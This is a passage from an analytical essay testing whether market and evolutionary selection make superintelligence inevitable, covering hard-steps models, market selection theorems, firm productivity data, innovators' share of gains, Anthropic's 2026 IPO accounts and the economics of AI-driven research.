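So there could easily be a handful of hard steps, but probably not dozens. Carter first thought there were only one or two. After the estimate of the Earth's habitable period fell, he raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

However, we can't tell from the dates how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson compares the problem to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when we only hear about the people who succeed. Even a lock that would usually take a million years to pick takes those people about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, because anyone who spent much longer on it ran out of time. The great steps in evolution could therefore be fairly evenly spaced whether the odds of completing them were poor or almost zero.

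*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) rejects Carter's premise that there was no apparent reason for intelligence to have been delayed. It examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps, which are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals, and of *Homo sapiens*. Geology suggests a reason for the delay. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had already passed. Humans may have appeared late because conditions couldn't support them earlier, so no unlikely step is needed to explain the timing.

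They also question whether an event that seems to have happened only once must have been unlikely. It may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out and leaving no trace. About 100 million years ago, for example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into part of its own cell, much as the ancestors of plants had done over a billion years ago. Biologists know of only three living species that descend from it. If its descendants had all died out long ago, we would think this had happened only once. Or the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following by taking the resources or changing the environment, as modern humans may have done to Neanderthals.

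This argument works well for the older steps, whose evidence has had billions of years to disappear. It is less convincing for technology. There had been enough oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before people arrived, and no earlier species was in our way during that time. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has pointed out that Australia, Madagascar and South America were isolated for tens of millions of years, in effect several separate trials, and none produced a species that built radio telescopes. Mills and colleagues note that traces of a very ancient industrial civilisation would be hard to recognise, which leaves some uncertainty but isn't evidence that one existed.

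They don't claim that they have disproved the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. Their alternative also requires that the rise of oxygen was likely, and nobody knows whether it was. Telescopes may eventually help test this, because if the alternative is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets.

### What breeders can do that nature doesn't

Biology gives little support to the advantage premise as a general law. Selection has strongly favoured greater intelligence in a few lineages but not in most, and has reduced intelligence in some. The outcome depends on whether the benefits of extra intelligence outweigh its drawbacks in the lineage's environment.

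But AI developers resemble the people who bred the guppies more than they resemble nature, because they choose the cleverest variants on purpose and supply the resources those variants need. A large-brained guppy in a laboratory doesn't have to find extra food. Shulman and Bostrom similarly point out that much natural selection is for traits such as resistance to parasites, while an engineer can work on intelligence alone. Deliberate selection for intelligence can be fast, since the guppies' brains became 9% larger in two generations, but that is a long way from a mind that outperforms people at nearly everything.

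The wasps' learning gradually got worse once nobody was selecting for it, apparently because its benefits in their ordinary lives didn't outweigh even its small disadvantages. A computer program doesn't decay in this way, but people can stop trying to build a better one. Competition will keep them trying only if somebody keeps finding that a more intelligent machine is worth its price.

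## Do markets reward the more intelligent competitor?

A breeder can select guppies for large brains directly, but a market rewards those who make money and keep it, so competition favours intelligence only where better thinking leads to more profit. Many economists have assumed that it usually does. According to the market selection hypothesis, competition ruins firms and traders who make bad decisions, until those that remain behave as if they were rational.

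### Alchian's travellers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that managers can't maximise profits on purpose, because every decision has a range of possible results and nobody knows which one will follow. He thought economists could still predict what kinds of firm would last, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on random roads, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only cars still moving are on that road, and their drivers seem to have planned well even though they chose it at random.

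Alchian acknowledged that this proves little. A firm only has to beat its actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf". It may also survive by luck, even for a century. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

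Other economists made stronger claims. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that in an actively competitive industry, only firms that get their decisions almost exactly right will survive. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that natural selection helps to justify treating firms as profit maximisers. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley quote both men and add that selection can only work on behaviour that somebody already practises.

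Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that biology is a poor guide here, because firms have no genes and people run them deliberately. A firm can try to change its environment, for example by lobbying for a tariff or buying a rival that threatens it. An intelligent firm may therefore use its advantage to escape competition, after which it can survive without staying intelligent.

Sidney Winter pointed out in 1964 that selection among firms works only if the habits that earned the profit persist and the profitable firms grow. If a baker makes a fortune from a good recipe and then retires, good bread doesn't become more common. Alchian expected good habits to spread through imitation as well, with rivals copying firms that did well.

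Even if profitable firms do reinvest, the best ones may not take over. They do in a model by Winter and Richard Nelson, where prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology. In real markets, prices move as firms grow, which can change which firms are profitable. Blume and Easley showed that inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones. Maximising profit can also conflict with survival. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. These firms keep only a limited reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. Firms that care more about survival keep more cash.

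### How a market can learn

Economists have clearer results about traders, because a trader's only job is to guess right. *The Market Organism*, a conference paper by Blume and Easley (2006), presents the simplest case.

In each round some event, such as rain, either happens or doesn't. Traders can buy tickets that pay a dollar if it rains and tickets that pay a dollar if it stays dry. Economists call markets complete when people can buy such a ticket for every possible outcome. Every trader saves the same share of their wealth each round and spends the savings on tickets. They also have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Given their beliefs, such a trader does best to spend a share of their savings on each outcome equal to the probability they give it. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 60% puts 60% of their savings into rain tickets.

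Let r₁ be the first trader's share of all wealth and p₁ the chance that this trader gives to rain, and so on for the others. As a fraction of a sure dollar, a rain ticket then costs the average belief, weighted by wealth:

q = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + …

If it rains, the first trader's new share of all wealth is:

r₁ × p₁ / q

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, with wealth in place of probability. If r₁ is the prior probability that the first trader's forecast is right, the new share is the revised probability. The price therefore changes just as an ideal statistician's forecast would, although none of the traders learns anything.

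Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6. Trader A believes 0.6, trader B believes 0.5, and they start with equal wealth, so a rain ticket costs 0.55. If it rains, A ends the round with 54.5% of the wealth, and if it stays dry, with 44.4%. Rain multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A dry round multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows each round by:

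0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

At that rate, A is 100 times richer than B after about 229 rounds, and the price is very close to the truth. But luck matters for a long time. B has a 29% chance of being ahead after 23 rounds, 18% after 100, and still 7% after 229.

Now suppose A saves 96% of their wealth each round and B saves 99%. Each round, B gains ln(0.99/0.96), or about 0.031, from saving more and loses 0.020 from forecasting worse. The net gain is about 0.011 a round, so B eventually owns nearly everything, and the price of a rain ticket settles permanently at the wrong value, 0.5. B would still win even if they put the chance of rain at 48% and so expected a dry day.

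Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index. If β is a trader's discount factor (a measure of patience, which here equals the share of wealth saved), p the true probability and b the trader's belief, the index is:

ln β − [p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))]

The term in square brackets is the relative entropy of the belief, which is zero when the belief is exactly right and grows as the belief gets worse. If a trader's index is lower than another's, that trader's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. In the example, A's index is −0.041 and B's is −0.030, so A's share shrinks toward zero.

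If the true probability of the event is 0.6, the traders are equally patient and none of them holds that exact belief, the price settles on the belief closest to it. Selection spreads good forecasting that already exists, but it can't make the price more accurate than the best trader's forecast.

### How general is the result?

Accurate forecasters can win without having logarithmic utility. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, the accurate forecasters prosper and the inaccurate ones lose out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that in economies with complete markets and total resources that stay within fixed limits, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on taste for risk. Beliefs matter because people who disagree trade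 with each other. Someone who is sure that a certain future won't happen will sell everything they would own in it, and if that future arrives, they have nothing.

The result can fail when markets are incomplete, and accurate traders can lose because they are accurate. Suppose some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Accurate traders see that it has become a poor investment, so they sensibly save less and spend more now. The optimists keep saving and can eventually own everything. Real markets are incomplete, since people can't insure against most of what might happen to a career or a company.

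Complete markets aren't always enough either. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) proved in *Market Selection* that the hypothesis holds if there is a bound on either total resources or people's relative risk aversion, meaning how strongly they avoid gambling with a given percentage of what they consume. If neither is bounded, the hypothesis can fail. In one of their examples, two traders end up consuming equal shares even though their beliefs keep diverging.

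The theorems also cover traders who learn, and these results count against equating winning with general intelligence. Among traders who learn by Bayes' rule, the market favours those who started with the fewest unknowns, provided that the truth was among the possibilities they considered. For example, a trader with a completely open mind about the chance of rain loses money on bad hypotheses before giving them up, while a trader who starts with three candidate probabilities, one of them right, loses much less.

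*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) finds that, for a learner with one unknown number, this loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing a hundred times as many rounds makes it about ten times larger. B, whose wrong belief is fixed, does much worse, losing a constant percentage every round.

But starting with a short list of possibilities is risky. Easley and colleagues compare Bayesian traders, who start with such a list, with "no-regret" learners, programs that assume nothing about how the world works and adjust their investments to do almost as well as the best fixed rule in hindsight. The no-regret learner loses nearly all its wealth if the truth is on the Bayesian's list, but the Bayesian loses nearly all its wealth if every item on the list is even slightly wrong. A Bayesian can also fall badly behind when the true probabilities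 change. So specialists do better while their picture of the world is exactly right and flexible traders do better otherwise, which gives broad intelligence its best chance in markets that keep changing.

### Traders who gain from being wrong

Noise traders are investors who trade on mistaken beliefs as if they were information. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that they can earn higher expected returns than rational investors. Noise traders' unpredictable moods make an asset's price riskier, which discourages better-informed traders from betting against them. Noise traders can earn more because they hold more of the risky asset, and risky assets pay more on average.

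However, expected returns don't determine who survives. A gambler who stakes everything on favourable odds in every round has an excellent expected return but will almost certainly end up with nothing. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues therefore examined long-run wealth in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), and found that traders who misjudge how much returns vary can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one.

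That model assumes that the noise traders don't affect prices. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, object that traders with hardly any money can still move prices. In their example, a noise trader with almost no wealth cuts the price of a stock from 0.5 to about 0.25. The trader does this by buying claims that pay out in the worst outcomes. Everyone else badly needs income in those outcomes, so a small purchase changes the price a lot.

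This weakens the case against noise traders less than it might seem, because the same effect on prices can make it harder for them to recover their losses. But it does mean accurate traders can own nearly everything while prices are still badly wrong. Since investors use prices to decide which projects to fund, they could still fund the wrong ones.

### From traders to firms

Firms fit the model much less well than traders do. Firms that make the same thing differ widely in productivity, which they wouldn't if competition quickly removed the worst of them. In his 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?*, Chad Syverson reports that within a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. In the estimates he collects, a plant keeps roughly 60–80% of its lead or lag after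 a year.

That persistence partly supports the selection premise, because Winter's first condition requires it. But if 70% of a lead survives each year, only about a sixth is left after five years, though some of this fading is probably measurement error. A firm that is better run today has to keep finding improvements, or its growth will spread methods that are no longer better than anyone else's.

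Ignorance explains some of the gaps. In an experiment that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2013, consultants gave free management advice to large textile plants in India. The plants adopted ordinary practices, such as tracking stock and maintaining machines before they broke, which raised productivity by about 17% in the first year. Many owners hadn't known about these practices or hadn't believed they would pay, and competition hadn't put them out of business.

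Selection also seems weaker in some countries than in others. In 2009 Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated that dividing capital and labour among plants as efficiently as the United States does would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. Errors in the data can look like misallocation under their method, so the true gains may be smaller. Still, governments can protect favoured firms from better ones through cheap credit or restrictions on who may enter a market.

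When economists measure a plant's productivity, they usually count its output in money, which mixes up how well the plant makes things with how much it can charge. Suppose one concrete plant pours 120 loads per worker and sells them for $80 each. Another pours 100 loads per worker and sells them for $100 each, because its customers have no other plant nearby. The first is better at making concrete, but the second counts as more productive because it takes in $10,000 per worker against the first plant's $9,600.

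In 2008 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated the effects of efficiency and demand on the survival of plants making nearly uniform goods, including concrete, sugar and plywood. They found that selection acts on profitability and only indirectly on productivity. Differences in demand mattered more for a plant's survival than differences in efficiency. A smarter manager could make an efficient plant even more efficient, but it might still close because demand is weak where it is located.

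There is some evidence that selection has weakened. Ryan Decker and colleagues found in 2020 that the gap in growth between productive and unproductive American businesses had narrowed since the 1980s, though in high-tech manufacturing this happened only after about 2000. In the same year, David Autor and colleagues reported that sales in many industries had shifted towards a few large and unusually productive firms. Both findings can be true because a few firms can gain a lot of market share while most others respond less to how productive they are. Both studies use data from before today's AI systems. These systems could strengthen selection if they help efficient firms expand, or weaken it if every firm can buy the same system.

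### When does profit follow intelligence?

Markets, then, select for profit, and among profitable competitors, for those who keep and reinvest what they earn. Patient, lucky or well-placed competitors can do both without being especially clever. Trader A, for example, would do just as well having always believed 0.6 for no good reason as having worked it out.

As with the guppy, greater intelligence helps a market competitor only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose A and B are equally patient again, but A has to buy the better forecast. If the forecast costs more than about 2% of A's wealth each round, B wins.

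A rival may also get the benefit of intelligence without paying for it. If prices reveal everything that informed traders know, anyone can learn it from the prices, and nobody gains from being informed. Blume and Easley cite a related result in which some traders pay for information and the uninformed traders remain in the market. Similarly, a company gains little from a brilliant analyst if its competitors can copy what it does.

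Profit tracks intelligence best when firms make similar decisions often, learn the results quickly, and have rivals who can't simply copy the better answer. A fund that places thousands of short-term bets a day meets these conditions fairly well. A drug company meets them less well because it may wait ten years to learn whether a decision was right, though a patent can then keep rivals from copying the drug. A large increase in intelligence might be worth almost nothing to a concrete plant with no competitor nearby.

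Where the conditions hold, markets favour just enough intelligence for the job. The fund has no reason to pay for a machine that can also write symphonies unless that machine trades better or costs less. Land mostly assumed that general machines would eventually do one or the other.

### Is weak selection enough?

Someone who believes superintelligence is eventually inevitable can accept all this and reply that selection has enough time for even a small advantage to compound. If firms that use smarter methods start out the same size as their rivals and grow 0.1% a year faster, they will be 100 times larger than those rivals after about 4,600 years.

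This is right if the advantage never disappears or reverses. But if A is at a disadvantage, as when B saves 99% and A saves 96%, more time only makes A's defeat more certain. An advantage is also unlikely to stay constant over thousands of years, because products, laws and rivals will all change many times.

Luck makes a single firm's advantage take much longer to show. Suppose luck changes the relative size of two firms by about 20% in a typical year. The effect of a steady advantage grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows with the square root of time. For the advantage to reach twice the typical effect of luck, a firm that grows 2% a year faster needs 400 years, which is longer than almost any company lasts, and a firm that grows 0.1% a year faster needs 160,000.

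Studies of financial markets have run into the same difficulty. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that investors with wrong beliefs can't survive indefinitely if everyone has the same preferences, but that with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". Even slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new traders replace those who die, and selection fails altogether. Prices are set by rich traders who were right in the past, and traders who have better beliefs now die before they can benefit much from being right.

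The best defence of weak selection is that it can work across a large population of firms. Among thousands of independent firms, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. A slightly better method can then become more common, provided that other firms inherit or copy it, even if no single firm lives long enough to profit much from it. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so luck could easily decide which of their methods survive.

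Firms can also adopt better technology without waiting for selection. A manager who sees that a new system cuts costs can buy it this year, a kind of decision covered by Dafoe's idea of vicarious selection. Useful AI could therefore spread even in an economy where badly run firms take decades to fail. How fast it spreads depends on whether managers recognise what is useful, which the Indian textile owners often didn't. Managers can only buy what is on sale, so someone must first expect to gain from building a more intelligent machine.

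## Would building superintelligence pay?

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's wage bill at about $50 trillion a year, which is the most that anyone could gain by automating work. A faster ship or a better spreadsheet saves employers a little of that money, but a machine that could do any job would save them most of it. Investors who expected to collect even a small share would therefore have a good reason to fund the research. Whether they would have a good reason to fund superintelligence depends on how much its builders could collect, and on whether they could collect it by building something less capable.

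### The case for full automation

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think tools that assist people will eventually lose to machines that replace them. A company can give its cleaners better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, but every room will still need a person in it. If the company instead builds a robot that does the whole job, it can make a thousand copies and clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of almost every job.

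The human bottleneck matters more as tools improve. Suppose a tool does 90% of a worker's job instantly. She still has to do the other 10%, so she can do at most ten times as much work as before. If the tool does 99%, she can do at most a hundred times as much. Automating the last 1% removes this limit, so it can be worth more than automating the first 99%.

But the example shows that robots are easy to multiply, not that they are cheap. A company can also clean a thousand rooms by hiring a thousand cleaners, and it will if cleaners with good equipment cost less than robots. Barnett and colleagues write that full replacements will "likely be far more competitive" in the long run, and conclude that creating them is inevitable. That forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because something likely may still not happen. A robot could also clean as well as a person without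 being close to superintelligent.

### What a growth model adds

*GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy by the research institute Epoch AI, quantifies the case for automation. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI and the efficiency of the software that uses it. As AI systems grow, they can do a larger share of the tasks people do now. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The loop resembles Land's, but each step has an equation that others can check and change.

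Potlogea and Ho report that, with the model's default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. They don't take these numbers literally, and call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. When they add investors' uncertainty and benefits that developers can't capture, the best initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than actual investment. They say they don't know why the gap is so large.

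One likely reason is that decisions in GATE are made by an imaginary planner who wants to maximise everyone's consumption over time, and nobody in the real economy has that role. The planner counts every benefit, while a company counts only those it can charge for. Epoch AI lists the absence of competing firms among the model's limitations. GATE is useful evidence that automation could be worth a great deal to the world, but it isn't evidence of whether the companies that build the machines would get their money back.

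### Who keeps the gains?

Economists use the term appropriability for the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated it by comparing profit margins with productivity growth in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. If a new method cuts the cost of a product, the innovator can at first hold the price a little above the new cost. Then patents expire, rivals copy the method or find a better one, and customers get the rest of the saving as lower prices.

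Nordhaus found that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and he assumed that this share shrinks by about 20% a year. If an innovation saves the world $100 a year, the innovator would keep $7 a year at the start, about $2.60 after five years and less than a dollar after ten. He estimated the innovator's share over the whole life of the innovation at 2.2%, with later profits discounted. His other estimates ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

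Nordhaus's 2.2% counts only profits above a normal return on investment, so a company can recover its research costs and make an ordinary profit without adding to it. The share also varies a lot between industries. Drug companies keep much more than makers of farm equipment, and Nordhaus thought information was especially hard to profit from because it is so cheap to copy. Even a small share of an enormous gain is a lot of money. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, 2.2% would be $1.1 trillion a year.

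The difficulty is reaching superintelligence, because each model along the way has to attract money for the next one. In an example with invented numbers, a company spends $20 billion on a model and has four months before its rivals catch up and competition pushes the price down to the running cost. To recover its money, it must earn $5 billion a month above running costs during those four months. If the next model costs three times as much and the lead stays the same, it must earn $15 billion a month. But if loyal customers let the company keep a fifth of its margin for another year after rivals catch up, the first model needs to earn only about $3.1 billion a month above running costs during the lead.

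A four-month lead is realistic. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone could download trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate is now a year old and relies on test scores, but customers may care more about reliability or security, where a rival could take longer to catch up.

### The accounts in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, giving an unusually clear view of one frontier developer's finances. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of that loss, $72.4 billion, is a non-cash charge, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Anthropic had issued investments that can turn into shares, and when its valuation rose,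 it had to record their higher value as a loss.

American rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in such a filing, but not the half-year accounts, so the most recent figures are less certain than the older ones:

| Anthropic | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | $0.39 billion | Annual accounts, which need an audit |
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts |
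| Operating loss in 2025 | $8.06 billion | Annual accounts |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company, half-year accounts |
| Operating loss, first half of 2026 | $0.69 billion | Company, half-year accounts |
| "Adjusted" operating profit, first half of 2026 | $1.62 billion | Company's own measure |
| Computing agreements for the next decade | Up to $807 billion | Newspaper's tally, some agreements conditional |
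| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion | Unnamed investors, through Reuters |

Customers therefore covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs in early 2026. Computing, the largest of these costs, fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year, according to Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). This is the best evidence so far for the funding premise, but it comes from a single, unusually successful company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual growth of AI developers at about threefold a year and mentions Anthropic as an exception.

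Even so, the hypothetical $20 billion model would have been hard to pay for. With a four-month lead, it would have to bring in $5 billion a month after running costs, while Anthropic's revenue in that half-year averaged $2.7 billion a month before running costs. But Anthropic's customers don't seem to leave whenever a rival catches up. The company says that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900. However, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so losing a few of them would hurt.

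Anthropic's future commitments are much larger than its present sales. The $807 billion figure in the Indian Express comes from a New York Times tally. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about $81 billion a year. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $147 billion a year, four and a half times the rate of early 2026. It could reach that quickly if growth continued, but it has to commit the money before anyone knows whether growth will continue.

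Investors currently cover the costs that revenue does not. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, about six times its total revenue since the start of 2023, so most of the money must have come from financing. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI developers in general depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Those expectations can change quickly. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in technology shares as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off soon. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. Meta was still trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

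Investment will have to grow if developers keep making larger models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need hundreds of billions of dollars, and says this could be justified if AI can automate significant parts of the economy. Investors would be betting on that future automation, and they could stop funding larger models well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

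### The wrong kind of AI

Even if investors keep paying for AI, they might pay for a kind other than superintelligence. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu helped develop the theory of directed technical change, which holds that prices, market size and policy influence which technologies people invent. An inventor earns more by improving something that sells at a high price or to a large market. These two incentives can conflict, because scarce things tend to be more expensive but have fewer users. When two technologies are good substitutes, market size usually matters more, and research goes to whichever is already ahead.

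GATE leaves this out. In the model, incentives can affect how soon tasks are automated but not the order in which they are automated. Epoch AI says it may add directed technical change.

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that markets can put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into giving them new things to do, such as teaching with software that shows what each pupil finds difficult. One reason is that the United States taxes labour more heavily than equipment. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and the employer pays another $12,500 in taxes on that wage, while a machine that does the same work costs $55,000 plus $2,750 in tax. The employer saves $4,750 by buying the machine, even though it costs $5,000 more than the worker before tax. Acemoglu and Restrepo also worry that a few large technology companies set the direction of research for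 everyone else.

This partly supports Mechanize's case and partly weakens it. If markets favour automation even when society gains little from it, they may deliver it sooner than its benefits to society justify. But if taxes are part of the reason, a government could change what companies build by changing the taxes.

### Did steering work for energy?

Clean energy is the best-tested case. In 2012, Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues modelled an economy that can use clean or dirty technology. Dirty technology starts ahead, so researchers can earn more by improving it, and each improvement makes it more attractive to the next researcher. A carbon tax and research subsidies can shift research to clean technology. If the two technologies are good enough substitutes, the government only has to intervene until clean technology is ahead, because researchers then prefer it. If they are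 poor substitutes, the government has to keep intervening.

Aghion and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 using several decades of car industry patents. When fuel prices, including taxes, rose by 10%, companies filed about 10% more patents for clean technologies such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6% fewer for petrol and diesel engines. Companies that had worked on dirty technology also tended to stay with it. The results supported both parts of the theory, that prices change what people invent and that earlier choices make later ones harder to change.

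Drago thinks AI could follow the same path as renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete, and which now often costs less than fossil fuel. Renewables produce closer to a third of the world's electricity than the nearly half he claims, which is roughly their share of generating capacity. He expects a large market for tools that keep people employed, because workers threatened by automation will pay for anything that helps them compete. He also thinks the work must start soon, while ordinary people still have wages to spend.

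I doubt this market would be enough by itself. A worker can buy a better tool, but her employer will keep her only if she and the tool together cost less than the machine or do something it can't. Solar and coal plants also produce the same electricity, whereas Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation provides something no tool can match. If they are right, assistive tools would need support for as long as people wanted to keep them.

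A bigger difference is that clean energy helps a little with every power station it replaces, while a single developer who carries on could be enough to build superintelligence. Solar power was a success even though the world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year, because emissions would otherwise have been higher. Steering can change which AI systems come first and delay the most dangerous ones, which may matter enormously for safety. But to rule out superintelligence for good, steering would have to leave nobody with both the money and a reason to try building it.

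### When more intelligence stops paying

Extra intelligence may stop being worth its price. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that however productive factories become, a string quartet still needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's time. When some tasks improve and others don't, the unimproved tasks take up a growing share of the cost and limit the gains from the rest.

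A simplified version of GATE shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose machines do a share f of all tasks for free and without limit, and people do the others. If workers can move to the remaining tasks, total output can rise to at most this multiple of its original level:

(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

Here ρ measures how easily one task can make up for another. GATE's default is −0.65, which means not very easily. If displaced workers can't move, the exponent is just 1/ρ and the gain is smaller:

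| Tasks automated | Highest output if workers move | Highest output if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

Real output would rise less, because this leaves out land, buildings and the cost of the machines. Still, the limits are high, which helps to explain why Potlogea and Ho came to think economists overrate Baumol's effect. But if half of all tasks are automated, making the machines ten times cleverer at *those* tasks adds nothing. The gains come from automating the other half. Some of those tasks may require hands, a licence or a customer's trust more than greater intelligence, so a competent robot plumber could add more to output than a machine that outthinks every physicist.

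Buyers face a similar limit. A firm that checks a million invoices a year might choose between a cheap model, which costs a tenth of a cent per invoice and makes mistakes on 1% of them, and the best model, which costs two cents and makes half as many mistakes. If each mistake costs $1 to fix, the cheap model costs the firm $11,000 in total and the best one $25,000. The best model is worth buying only if a mistake costs more than $3.80. As cheap models improve, they will be the better buy for more and more work.

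But some customers will always want the better model. A trading fund, a chip designer or an army gains by being better than its rivals, so the standard it has to meet rises as they improve. These buyers are the most plausible source of lasting demand for intelligence beyond the human level. They are a much smaller market than employers as a whole, but they include some of the world's richest organisations.

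### Can AI research pay for its own next step?

Developers might need much less money if AI systems did the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wouldn't necessarily lead to Good's intelligence explosion, because ideas can get harder to find as the easy ones run out. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same.

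Their answer depends on whether AI can add to research effort as fast as further progress requires. The software behind AI has become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled each year. On these figures, the next tripling in efficiency will arrive as fast as the last one only if research effort triples again. More efficient software makes AI more capable, which adds to research effort. If AI alone could triple that effort, progress would sustain itself.

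They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. For AI to triple research effort as a result, each point would have to increase that effort by about 15%.

Their best estimate is that each point a model gains raises productivity by 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, during a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points, and 9% growth compounded 16 times is roughly a fourfold increase. At that rate, a 7-point gain multiplies research effort by about 1.9. Research effort needs to triple, so people and chips have to supply the rest.

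This is a very rough calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, which would make the true rate lower still. They also think the rate is rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did, and they don't rule out self-sustaining progress in the near future. Even self-sustaining progress could be limited by a shortage of chips for experiments, of data, or of good judgment about which problems to work on.

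AI research that saves enough effort to sustain further research also may not earn enough money to fund it. AI might become very good at improving its own software, where a computer can check the results quickly, without getting much better at the messy work that most customers pay for. Capability at AI research would then accelerate while revenue lagged, and investors would still have to pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a financial loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more computing power, but they haven't yet estimated how strong it is.

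### Cheap labour or superintelligence?

Employers could save most of their wage bill with machines that are cheaper than their workers and no better at the job. The profit motive is therefore a much clearer reason to build such machines than to build superintelligence.

But cheap competent labour would include cheap AI researchers. Even if they couldn't sustain progress alone, they would lower the cost of building more capable systems, and somebody might then pay for one to cure a disease or beat a competitor. Copying reduces a leader's profits, but it also spreads the methods that make the next attempt cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700. If the cost of a trillion-dollar project fell by the same factor, it would be about $1.4 billion. Nobody knows what superintelligence would cost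 today, or whether that cost would fall like this.

Governments don't need a profit. They can pay for research whose benefits go to everyone, or buy a system because they fear a rival will have it first. The American defence budget is more than ten times the $81 billion a year that Anthropic's agreements might cost, so a large state could keep a project going after investors gave up. State funding makes the funding premise easier to meet, but it also replaces many buyers with a few officials who can change their minds. Drago cites the Apollo programme as proof that a government can push a technology far ahead of what markets would support, but Congress lost interest in paying for more after the programme succeeded, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

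## Are AI systems themselves evolving, and towards what?

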